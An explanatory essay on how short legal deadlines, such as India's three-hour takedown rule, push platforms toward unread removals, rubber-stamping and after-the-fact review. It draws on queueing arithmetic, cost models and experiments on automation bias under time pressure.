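# How Response-Time Deadlines Displace Human Review of Automated Decisions

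## What is a response-time mandate, and when does a human really decide?

A response-time mandate is a binding rule that requires someone to take a specified action within a fixed time after a specified event. Governments write such rules where delay itself causes harm. For example, companies must report data breaches within days, and platforms must take down unlawful posts within hours. People also expect a person to make many of these decisions, and sometimes the law explicitly requires it. Critics of short deadlines argue that they conflict with this expectation and displace human review.

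In India, for example, a social media platform has three hours to remove or disable access to content after it receives a government or court order. The limit was 36 hours until amendments took effect on 20 February 2026, according to ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026). In principle, someone at the platform reads the order. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, lists what that person would have to assess in its *Comments on the Draft IT Second Amendment Rules, 2026*, including whether the complaint is in good faith, whether the content meets the legal threshold, and whether the public interest weighs the other way. If the post is a joke in Tamil about a state minister, the platform also needs a Tamil speaker who understands it, possibly in the middle of the night. Three hours is plenty of time to read a post, but a short time to find out what it means and whether the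 law forbids it.

A response-time mandate sets a trigger that starts the clock, an act the company must perform, a deadline, and a penalty for missing it. In India, the clock starts when a platform receives an order, and the platform then has three hours to remove or block the content. The time of receipt is easy to establish, whereas a clock that starts when a company "becomes aware" of something leaves room to argue about when that was. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post. The Supreme Court Observer, a website about India's highest court, describes the choice as to "remove first and review later" or put that protection at risk.

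The remaining part is whether anything can suspend or extend the deadline. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, but the company may report later if it gives reasons for the delay, and it may send the details in stages. A deadline without this flexibility is harsher than its length suggests. For example, if an order could refer to either of two videos and the deadline isn't paused while the platform asks which one the authority meant, the safe course is to take down both.

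### Reporting, action and decision deadlines

A reporting deadline, such as the 72-hour breach rule, limits the time for telling an authority or affected people that something has happened. An action deadline, such as India's three-hour takedown rule, limits the time for stopping, removing, isolating or withdrawing something. A decision deadline limits the time for reaching a reasoned judgment on a case, including an appeal. The Indian amendments also contain a decision deadline, since they shortened the period for resolving users' grievances, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

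Reporting deadlines interfere least with human review. A company can send a sparse report on day three and correct it on day ten, and nobody loses a post or account in the meantime. Writing the report does take time, often from the people fixing the problem. Decision deadlines explicitly limit the time for review, and whether that limit does harm depends on its length and the caseload.

Action deadlines are the difficult kind because the action usually depends on a judgment that the rule doesn't mention. To remove an unlawful post within three hours, a person or system must first decide that the post is the one the order describes and that the order is valid. When the action is easy to reverse, most of that judgment can wait. For example, a bank can freeze a suspicious transfer at night and release it in the morning. But if a post about tomorrow's election is wrongly removed, restoring it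 next week undoes little of the harm.

### In, on and over the loop

Discussions of who decides often use the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If the person does nothing, no decision takes effect with a human in the loop, but every decision does with a human on the loop.

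Baum and Laux place the border between the two between levels five and six of an older scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. Baum and Laux regard this single step on the scale as a change in kind. They are surely right where deadlines are concerned, because at level six a busy reviewer's failure to respond counts as consent.

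A human over the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews its aggregate performance without deciding individual cases (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission uses "over" and "on" for the same arrangement. The distinction is still useful because some systems act too fast for anyone to supervise them live. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency brake, which no driver can overrule in time but whose sensitivity a person can set beforehand. The Singapore framework likewise calls a human in the loop unfeasible in high-speed financial trading.

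A person's position in a process, whether in, on or over the loop, is almost no evidence of whether that person examined the case. The Singapore framework describes the person in the loop as keeping full control. Darapaneni and colleagues call this arrangement the strongest and the slowest, but add that it decays into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. They also say that vigilance fades on the loop and that people over the loop notice harm to individuals late. Baum and Laux go further and hold that someone who must click "approve" on every case is a component of the process and does not oversee it by clicking. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the same view. This view is partly a matter of definition, since Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone outside the chain of decision, but under any definition a person can approve a case without examining it.

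### What a reviewer needs

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. European data protection guidance has included parts of this list for years. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) calls for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, lists time first among seven tests for whether a human is really deciding. The debate over autonomous weapons produced a similar idea. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a campaign group's 2013 report on British weapons, and in their account it includes the capacity to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes".

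If any one of the four is missing, the review fails, though it usually still looks like a review. Several of the following cases come from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions.

- **Information.** On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots knew too little about the system, had too little training on it, and hesitated or struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.
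- **Time.** Frontex, the EU's border agency, put the average time a border guard has to decide whether a traveller is legitimate at 12 seconds. Wagner doubts that a guard gets much longer to question an automated tip.
- **Competence.** In the Basque Country, judges and police use a scale called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many reportedly lacked the training to interpret the scores, and in some instances they simply followed them.
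- **Authority.** In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm worked.

Real failures usually involve more than one of these conditions, and in Polish job centres all four failed at once. Between 2014 and 2019, the centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but the EDPS recounts that they had excessive workloads and little training, that the output was hard to check against the person in front of them, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

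Four conditions are arguably too few. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require causal power and epistemic access, which roughly match authority and information, and add self-control and "fitting intentions". An overseer who does not want to reduce a risk will not reduce it. The EDPS illustrates this with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax records against welfare claims to generate debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management had set volume targets.

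The EDPS reads Robodebt as a failure of intention. One could equally say that the targets deprived staff of time and of any authority they could use without getting into trouble. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts willingness as part of a person's capacity to intervene and warns about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of a system's output. So the four conditions are enough if "authority" means authority a person can exercise without reprisal. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks for this kind of authority and for a maximum workload for each shift.

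### No reviewer, a rubber stamp, and review after the act

A decision made with no person involved, such as an online shop's product recommendation, is easy to recognise. Rubber-stamping is approval by a person who does not examine the case. Wagner calls the result "quasi-automation" and worries that it escapes legal safeguards written for fully automated decisions, since a human is formally present. The AEPD's guidance closes that gap, at least in principle, because it treats an organisation that fabricates human involvement as still making a decision based solely on automated processing.

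Rubber-stamping and careful agreement look much the same from the outside. Wagner treats very rare disagreement with the machine as a warning sign, which is reasonable but not conclusive, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system will also agree nearly all the time. A better test is to insert known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. The EDPS checklist includes such a test.

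A person who reviews a decision after it takes effect may have all the information, time, competence and authority they need, but the post is already down or the account already frozen. Their review can correct the decision but cannot prevent the harm in between. The EDPS gives the example of police arresting and searching people picked out by a system, then releasing them once a human has looked at the case. Baum and Laux focus on whether a person can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. A batch of decisions that waits overnight for approval therefore still gets live supervision, with a delay, while a weekly audit of decisions already in force can change only later ones.

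### The claim under test

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, said the new timelines "eliminate any meaningful human review", in a statement reproduced in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users*. The general claim is that shortening a response-time mandate eliminates meaningful review of the decisions it covers, or delays it until after the act. The Indian government replied that three hours is within the platforms' capability, ThePrint reported. Platforms may well be able to remove a post within three hours, but that does not mean they can also judge it in that time.

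The difficult part of the claim is showing that the deadline causes the loss of human review. It would count against the claim if platforms met a shorter deadline by hiring more reviewers who still examined each case properly, because the deadline would then have cost money without displacing human judgment.

So would evidence that volume or cost was driving automation anyway, and there is a fair amount of that already. In 2019, seven years before India's three-hour rule, Wagner described Facebook's outsourced moderators as having a few seconds for each item. Where human review was already that brief, a new deadline had little of it to displace. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose employee checks some three hundred proposals a day from an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking a series of actions with limited supervision. That leaves about 96 seconds per proposal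 in an eight-hour day, even though the example involves no legal deadline. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue" among people who use such agents. After repeated requests for permission, they stop paying close attention to what they are permitting. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners widely expected to move from in the loop to on the loop as their confidence in the systems grew. One, speaking about the energy industry, discussed how to "incrementally release the human".

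None of this refutes the claim, since a deadline could still speed up a change that was already under way. But finding short deadlines and heavy automation together proves little, because legislators impose short deadlines where cases are numerous and harm spreads fast, and companies would automate there anyway. Better evidence would be that reviewers start spending less time on each case, or examining a smaller share of cases before the act, when the deadline shortens, and that similar cases outside the rule show no such change.

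## How can a shorter deadline push human review out?

A company that faces a shorter deadline can hire more reviewers and keep examining each case properly. The number it needs depends mostly on whether cases arrive steadily or in bursts, and whether it hires them depends largely on the penalties it faces. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

### A steady flow of notices

Suppose a platform receives 100 notices an hour, a reviewer needs six minutes for each, and 11 reviewers are on duty. The notices bring ten hours of work every hour, so ten reviewers would have no slack and the backlog would tend to grow. The eleventh supplies the slack. Notices still have to queue sometimes, because they arrive at random moments and some take longer than six minutes. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the chance that a notice waits longer than a time t before a reviewer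 opens it:

P(wait exceeds t) = C · exp(−(cμ − λ)t)

- λ is the average number of notices that arrive in an hour, here 100.
- μ is the average number that one reviewer finishes in an hour, here 10.
- c is the number of reviewers, here 11.
- C is the chance that a new notice finds every reviewer busy and has to wait at all. It follows from λ, μ and c, and comes to about 0.68.
- t is the time in hours, and exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets.

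The team's spare capacity, cμ − λ, is 110 − 100 = 10 notices an hour. Five minutes is a twelfth of an hour, so the share of notices that wait longer than five minutes is 0.68 × exp(−10/12), or roughly 30%. The share that wait longer than an hour is 0.68 × exp(−10), or about 3 in 100,000. If the clock runs until the reviewer has finished, about 4 notices in 10,000 take more than an hour.

So when notices arrive steadily, a deadline of hours is easy to meet. Even a deadline of minutes would be feasible, since with 14 reviewers fewer than 1% of notices would wait more than five minutes. A platform with this workload could keep human review when a government cuts the deadline from 36 hours to three, so the shorter deadline would be a poor explanation for dropping it.

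### A burst

In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe a simulator that Facebook built to plan its human review. They explain that textbook formulas don't fit Facebook's system because the rates of arrival and review change over time and do not always match. They also show that when reviewers lose a little spare time, waits can grow much longer. In one example, reviewers in Texas take over an extra queue of posts. The share of their time spent on cases rises from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision goes from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 3 minutes to 22).

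Suppose a riot brings the illustrative platform 3,000 extra notices at once. At six minutes each, they take 300 hours to review. If the regular team keeps up with the ordinary notices, the platform needs about 8 extra reviewers working at the same time to clear the extra ones in 36 hours, 100 to clear them in three hours, and 300 to clear them in one.

With 36 hours, the platform might not even need extra reviewers. If the notices are handled in order, its 11 regular reviewers reach the last of the 3,000 after about 27 hours. In three hours they reach only 330. If a burst like this came once a week without warning, the platform would have to pay a standby team of 100 for 16,800 hours a week to get 300 hours of work. Few companies would pay for that, although a large one can temporarily reassign reviewers from other tasks.

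Languages make this worse because reviewers can take only the cases that match their skills. Facebook sorts cases into queues by language, region and suspected violation. Suppose the 100 notices an hour are split evenly across ten languages. One reviewer per language would have no slack, so each language needs two, and the platform needs 20 reviewers instead of the 11 that would be enough if everyone could review every language. Staffing one position around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, even for a language that brings three notices a night.

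Hiring more reviewers also can't shorten the review itself, only the wait for it. If a lawyer needs four hours to find out whether an order is valid, a three-hour deadline rules out that review however many lawyers are on staff. Makhijani and colleagues note a milder version of the problem, a trade-off between assigning a post to the best available reviewer and deciding on it quickly.

### When review stops paying

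A platform that can't review every notice in time could review some late. Its choice depends on how much lateness would cost compared with removing the material unread. James Grimmelmann and Pengfei Zhang model this kind of choice in an article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *From the DMCA to the DSA* (2023). In their model, a platform knows only the probability that a post is harmful. It can leave the post up, take it down, or pay to find out for certain. If the platform is liable for the harm, it takes a post down unread when finding out would cost more than the revenue it expects to save by keeping harmless posts.

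Their model has no clock. A deadline adds the risk that the review finishes late, so a company removes material unread when

(1 − p)W < r + qF

- p is the chance that the material is unlawful.
- W is the cost to the company of a wrong removal, such as lost revenue or an angry user.
- r is the cost of a review.
- q is the chance that the review is late.
- F is the expected penalty for lateness, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that anyone imposes it.

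The left side is the average cost of removing an item unread, and the right side is the cost of reviewing it. If p = 0.6, W = 5, r = 1 and F = 500, removing it unread costs 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average. When one review in a thousand is late (q = 0.1%), review costs 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it is cheaper. When one in a hundred is late (q = 1%), review costs 1 + 5 = 6, so it is cheaper for the company to remove everything of this kind unread. The two costs are equal at q = 0.2%, or two late reviews in a thousand.

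A rising risk of lateness also changes which posts a person reads. With the same W, r and F:

| Chance that a review is late | Review pays only if the chance that the post is unlawful is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 70% |
| 0.2% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 30% |
| 1% | no post is worth reviewing |

About 4 in 10,000 of the steady platform's reviews finish after an hour, which puts it near the top of this table. After the riot, with a three-hour deadline and no extra reviewers, the same platform would be late with almost nine in ten of the new notices, far beyond the bottom row. At that rate, the company would remove even a post that is almost certainly lawful, because in this example it is penalised for missing the deadline, whatever the post contains. If the rule penalised only unlawful material, the company could safely leave such a post up.

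This happens largely because W is small. A post is usually worth more to its author and readers than to the platform, so Grimmelmann and Zhang find that a liable platform gives up on review sooner than would be best for society. Legal scholars call the result collateral censorship. The law could raise W, though in the example with q = 1%, W would have to rise from 5 to more than 15 before review was worthwhile for the platform again. *Why there is no due process online* (2019) describes European regulators pressing for more and faster removals while doing much less about wrongful ones. For example, the European Commission proposed requiring platforms to restore wrongly removed content, but the European Parliament suggested requiring them only to hear the complaint and explain the decision.

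A laboratory experiment in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) supports the part of this argument about penalties. In the experiment, 148 students played a game in pairs. One player acted as a platform and had 15 seconds to judge whether a maze had a solution, which stood for judging whether to take a post down. Each wrong decision to keep a post up added ten percentage points to the player's risk of losing all the earnings from a set of five rounds, while a wrong removal cost the player little or nothing. With practice, players became less accurate and more inclined to remove posts. They got 28% of decisions wrong over the first 15 rounds and 42% over the last 15, when 72% of the mistakes were wrongful removals.

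Every player had the same 15 seconds, so the experiment can show the effect of lopsided penalties but not of a shorter deadline. Fiala and Husovec also tested a remedy in which the other player could appeal to an outside body and the platform had to pay if it lost. Wrongful removals fell from 30% to 19% of the platform's initial decisions. The platform's first decisions also became more accurate on easy mazes, but not on difficult ones (55% correct, against 56% without the appeals body). Making a company pay for wrongful removals can make it want to review more carefully, but it does little for a reviewer who doesn't have enough time to find the answer.

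### How companies adapt

The cheapest way to meet a shorter deadline is often to let software act alone on more cases. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a system at Meta, Facebook's parent company, in which software removes posts that its models classify as unambiguously harmful, then selects which of the remaining posts go to a human reviewer. To meet a tighter deadline, a company with such a system can keep human review but lower the score at which a post counts as unambiguously harmful, so that fewer posts reach a person.

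Obeying by default needs even less technology. The company treats every notice or order as valid and carries it out. This may be reasonable for court orders, which a judge has already considered, but it is risky for notices from the public. Grimmelmann and Zhang point out that people can send notices without investigating anything. If everybody does so, a notice no longer helps a platform tell harmful posts from harmless ones. A platform known to comply with every notice therefore invites more careless ones, which add to the volume that made review hard.

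Where a law or a company's own policy requires a human decision, the obvious way to meet a shorter deadline is to rubber-stamp. After the riot, the 11 reviewers have 3,300 notices to decide, including the ordinary ones, and 33 working hours between them in a three-hour window. That leaves 36 seconds per notice instead of six minutes, but the company can still prove that a person approved every removal.

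A platform can also block material before anyone complains about it, which saves it the cost of handling a notice later. De Chiara, Manna and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms*, model a filter that blocks more lawful uploads as the platform makes it stricter. Because unlawful uploads are rare, even a low error rate can block many lawful ones. Suppose that 1% of a million uploads are unlawful, and that a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 0.9% of the lawful ones. It would block 9,000 unlawful uploads and 8,910 lawful ones. Nobody sends a notice about these uploads, so no response deadline starts.

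A platform could also move its reviewers to appeals. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised*, reads the EU's Digital Services Act as explicitly requiring human moderation only when a user challenges a decision. This would save a lot of review time because few users do. Fiala and Husovec cite objection rates that are often below 1% of removed content. If users appealed the decisions on 1% of the 3,000 posts, the reviewers would have 30 cases, or three hours of work for one person instead of 300. These reviewers may have all the time they need, and their review may be meaningful, but each post is already down when they open the case.

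Hiring is the only response that keeps human review before the company acts. It is realistic when notices arrive at a steady rate or the company can bring in trained people from other work. It is least realistic for rare languages and specialist questions, where software often most needs correcting. Companies can also combine responses, for instance by hiring reviewers for the main languages and automating the rest.

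### Why outsiders rarely see the change

A platform that removes a post after two hours meets a three-hour deadline whether a lawyer, a tired contractor or a program made the decision. Speed statistics and records that a person clicked "approve" therefore can't distinguish a company that hired more reviewers from one that stopped reading the posts.

A low complaint rate is weak evidence that decisions are accurate, because people also stop complaining when it achieves nothing. When Fiala and Husovec's experiment had no outside appeals body, players challenged 20% of removals in the early rounds and 12% in the later ones, although wrongful removals had become more common.

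A deadline can change which cases people review even if the number of reviews stays the same. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) defines the cost of leaving a post in the queue as the chance that it breaks the rules multiplied by the views it is likely to attract while it waits. A fixed deadline gives the company a reason to rank posts by how long they have waited instead. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a queue in which posts likely to need escalation came first. When they gave more weight to waiting time, the company missed fewer of its own deadlines, but the escalated posts waited longer. In a case like this, the company has as many reviewers as before, but they spend more of their attention on posts that are about to be late and less on urgent ones.

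Companies have most of the information an outsider would need but publish little of it. Makhijani and colleagues used simulated data for their charts and obscured the scales to protect company information. Daphne Keller and Paddy Leerssen warn in *Facts and Where to Find Them* that debates about platforms' responsibilities can become speculation without transparency from the platforms. European rules have improved disclosure somewhat. Enarsson cites a public EU database in which about 49% of moderation decisions are fully automated. But that figure covers moderation in general, so it does not measure how much of the automation results from deadlines.

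### Do volume and cost explain it anyway?

The penalty inequality assumes that a reviewer always gets the answer right. If hurried reviewers make mistakes, review is worth less to the company, and it gives up on review sooner. The inequality also assumes that each late review carries its own penalty. German hate speech law, as Fiala and Husovec describe it, threatens fines of up to €50 million for systematically failing to remove certain content within 24 hours. Under a rule like that, a single late review carries almost no penalty, so a company can take its time over a hard case. Wrong removals also hurt some companies more than others. Google contests many requests to remove search results under the EU's "right to be forgotten", and Fiala and Husovec suggest this is because gaps in its results would damage its product. So a short deadline doesn't lead every company to remove material unread.

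A more serious objection is that volume and cost would push people out even without a deadline. The inequality allows for this. In the top row of the table, no review is late, yet the company still removes any post that is more than 80% likely to be unlawful without anyone reading it, because reading it costs more than it saves. Fiala and Husovec also describe a 2004 test in which a researcher, Nas, posted an out-of-copyright text from 1871 and sent complaints to ten Dutch providers in the name of an invented rights holder. Seven removed or blocked it. Copyright rules typically ask providers to act "expeditiously" and set no number of hours, so fear of liability and the cost of checking were apparently enough to make these providers comply.

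Enarsson considers human review of most moderation decisions practically unfeasible because of their volume alone, though "unfeasible" may partly mean "expensive". Makhijani and colleagues report that Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020. At six minutes each, reading them all would have taken a little over 4,000 full-time reviewers. That would be expensive for a single category of content, but Facebook already contracted thousands of reviewers. Cost is probably a better explanation here than volume, and it can limit human review even without a deadline.

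The objection is right about a great deal of automation, but not all of it. A small forum that receives only three notices a month will still have trouble meeting a one-hour deadline if a notice arrives at three in the morning. When the EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content was still a proposal, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, objected that it would fall hardest on the services least able to comply and would leave most services almost no chance to check whether a notice was accurate. If small services with few notices also stop checking them when a deadline shortens, volume can't be the reason they stop.

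On a large platform, the number of reviewers needed to handle a burst of cases is the hours of work divided by the hours allowed, so a short deadline is hardest to meet with human review where volume is already high. Cost and volume alone, however, would mainly remove people from decisions about common, clear-cut material, where they add least. A deadline should also remove them from doubtful cases, especially those that arrive at night, in a burst or in a language that few of the company's reviewers can read.

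## How well do people judge when they are hurried?

Reviewers who still check decisions after a deadline shortens may have less time for each case. People who decide faster usually make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. How many more mistakes they make depends on the task and how much time they had to begin with.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people a 20-minute series of logic puzzles online. In each puzzle, participants chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. Some saw a timer set to a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, which turned red when the time ran out, but they could keep working after that. Without AI help, people who saw no timer took 86 seconds per puzzle on average and scored 66%, while those who saw the timer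 took 44 seconds and scored 51%.

The hurried group might look better to an employer. At those averages, it finishes about 82 puzzles an hour instead of 42 and earns about 42 points instead of 28. But it also loses about 40 points an hour to mistakes, compared with 14 for the unhurried group, and a manager who counts finished cases would not see that loss.

More time improves accuracy only up to a point. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one, accuracy was about 60% when the photographs appeared for a fifth of a second and close to 90% when they appeared for two seconds, which was about as good as with no limit. In other experiments, people still did worse with two seconds than with eight or ten. Without time pressure,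 people typically answer in five or six seconds. So a deadline does little harm to accuracy if it still gives reviewers the time they need.

### When the machine answers first

Most reviewers of automated decisions see what the machine has decided, which exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. A person may overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or may act on a wrong output without checking it. The paper cites a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which found that wrong advice from medical software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%.

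Automation bias can occur without a deadline, so the question is whether hurry makes it worse. Swaroop and colleagues tested this by giving some participants an AI recommendation with a short explanation, either with the puzzle or after their first answer. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time. The rest of its advice was poor, meaning a wrong medicine or one that worked but was second-best. A participant who always followed the AI would have scored 70%. Each cell in this table gives the result without the timer and then with it.

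| When the AI's advice appeared | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

The timer lowered the average score by 15 percentage points for people without AI and by only three for people with it. But people who saw the AI's advice straight away followed poor advice much more often when the timer was running. The average score doesn't reflect this, presumably because following the AI more readily also gained them points on the puzzles it got right. For human review, the puzzles the AI got wrong matter most, because the reviewer's job is to catch its mistakes.

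Two other experiments suggest that the effect of extra time depends on whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, by Rastogi and colleagues, people predicting students' performance saw the AI's prediction at the start, and extra time helped them move away from it when it was wrong. But in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people doing spatial reasoning and counting tasks gave a first answer before seeing the AI's, and they were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider.

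The two findings are compatible if hurried people stick with whichever answer came first, as Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. In most review jobs the machine's answer comes first, because the reviewer opens a post that software has already flagged or a transaction it has already blocked. Hurry should therefore make these reviewers rely on the machine more. A company could ask them to commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's, but in the timed puzzles this took 55 seconds instead of 41. A company struggling to meet a deadline may not want to spend a third more time on every case.

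People may also keep hurrying after a deadline is gone. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. The timer did not significantly increase their reliance on poor advice (56%, against 51% without it), perhaps partly because people who had already worked under the timer stayed fast after it disappeared. If reviewers do the same, a few urgent orders a day could speed up their work on cases that have no deadline.

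People also differed a lot. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into two halves by how often they followed poor advice. The half that followed it less often scored better than both the unaided participants and the AI alone, even with the timer running, so at least some people can work quickly with a machine and still correct it. The other half did not beat both. Which half someone belonged to was fairly predictable from their first ten minutes.

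### Experiments where hurry did less damage

Hua and colleagues ran a face-matching experiment with 129 members of the public. Each saw 78 pairs of faces, some for two seconds, some for five and some for ten, and could then take as long as they liked to answer. They then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. Their first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten, and their final answers were right 78% and 80% of the time. The system's advice helped most when people had seen the faces for the shortest time, and it narrowed the accuracy gap between two-second and ten-second viewing from about five percentage points to two.

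The system's mistakes had a larger effect. When it was wrong, the number of correct answers fell by 44% after two seconds, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The difference between speeds was not statistically significant, and each person saw only two of these mistakes at each speed, so this is only weak evidence that hurry made the mistakes more harmful.

The system alone would have been right 92.3% of the time, more often than the people supervising it. Judging by their final scores, they disagreed with at least one in seven of its correct decisions. Human review therefore can't be assumed to improve decisions. This doesn't make rubber-stamping a good idea in general, since these were untrained people working from memory with a machine far better at the task than they were.

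Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The participants did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit. Working alone, participants were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the limit and 15.3 with it. With the AI's estimate, they were off by 11.7 without the limit and 12.2 with it.

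Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often wrong advice turned a correct judgment into an incorrect one. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for a type of DNA test. Wrong advice made 38 of the 560 estimates incorrect, or about 7%, while good advice corrected 29. The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often people abandoned a correct judgment when the AI was wrong. The 38 cases were evenly split, with 19 under the time limit and 19 without it. The average error in those cases was larger with the limit (27.8 points) than without it (19.4 points), but with so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

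In Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, 35 emergency, surgical and critical care clinicians decided whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They listened to a report lasting about 90 seconds, then had 30 more seconds to finish deciding. Without AI support, about 56% of their decisions were correct. When a display summarised the case and then recommended what to do, about two-thirds were correct, although a quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

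These clinicians rarely adopted the wrong advice. The wrong advice applied to 102 decisions, but in 31 of them the clinician had answered and moved on before the advice appeared. In the other 71, clinicians switched to the wrong answer twice and gave it as their first answer six times. The experiment is weaker evidence that the recommendations helped, because answers that clinicians settled on before the recommendation appeared were also more accurate than answers without AI (64% against 56%). Everyone had a time limit, so the experiment can't show what effect a shorter one would have had.

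*Offloading Score* (2026) cites "robust evidence" from Swaroop, Hua, Rosbach and others that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. But Rosbach and colleagues call the findings on automation mixed, and point to an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reliance. It makes sense for a hurried person to follow a machine more often if it is usually right. There is fairly good evidence that hurried people follow machines more often, at least when the machine's answer comes first, but the evidence that they accept more of its mistakes is weaker and depends heavily on the alien puzzles.

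### Too little to do

A short deadline that applies day and night also requires somebody to keep watch when almost nothing happens, which people do badly. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. A reviewer on a night shift could therefore miss the one difficult case despite having plenty of time for it.

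A steady stream of cases can be just as dull if the machine is usually right. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrating on borderline answers, or choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Choosing easy answers may be good for morale, but it's a poor way to find errors. The study examined how participants experienced the work and did not measure how many errors they caught. Security teams face a similar problem when their software raises more alerts than they can investigate.

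### Measuring a rubber stamp

To tell whether reviewers examine their cases, a company or regulator can look at the seconds reviewers spend on each case, the share of machine outputs they overturn, and the share of planted errors they catch, but all three measures can be misleading.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. It is good evidence of poor review when it is plainly too short, since nobody can read a ten-page file in five seconds. But five seconds is normal for comparing two faces, so the figure means little unless the reader knows the task. A long time is even weaker evidence of how well people reviewed a case. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer when more depended on their decisions, yet they tended to defer more to an AI that was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people took much longer over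 extremely persuasive explanations without deciding more accurately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) kept each case on the screen for at least 20 seconds, and an employer could do the same to raise the average time without making reviewers think any more about each case.

The share of decisions that reviewers overturn depends on the machine's error rate as well as on the reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 decisions from different machines, and each overturns 18, all of them mistakes. Both have an overturn rate of 1.8%, but if the first machine made 20 mistakes and the second made 200, the first reviewer missed two and the second missed 182. A high overturn rate doesn't guarantee good review either. The people in Hua and colleagues' experiment often overruled the face recognition system, mostly when it was right.

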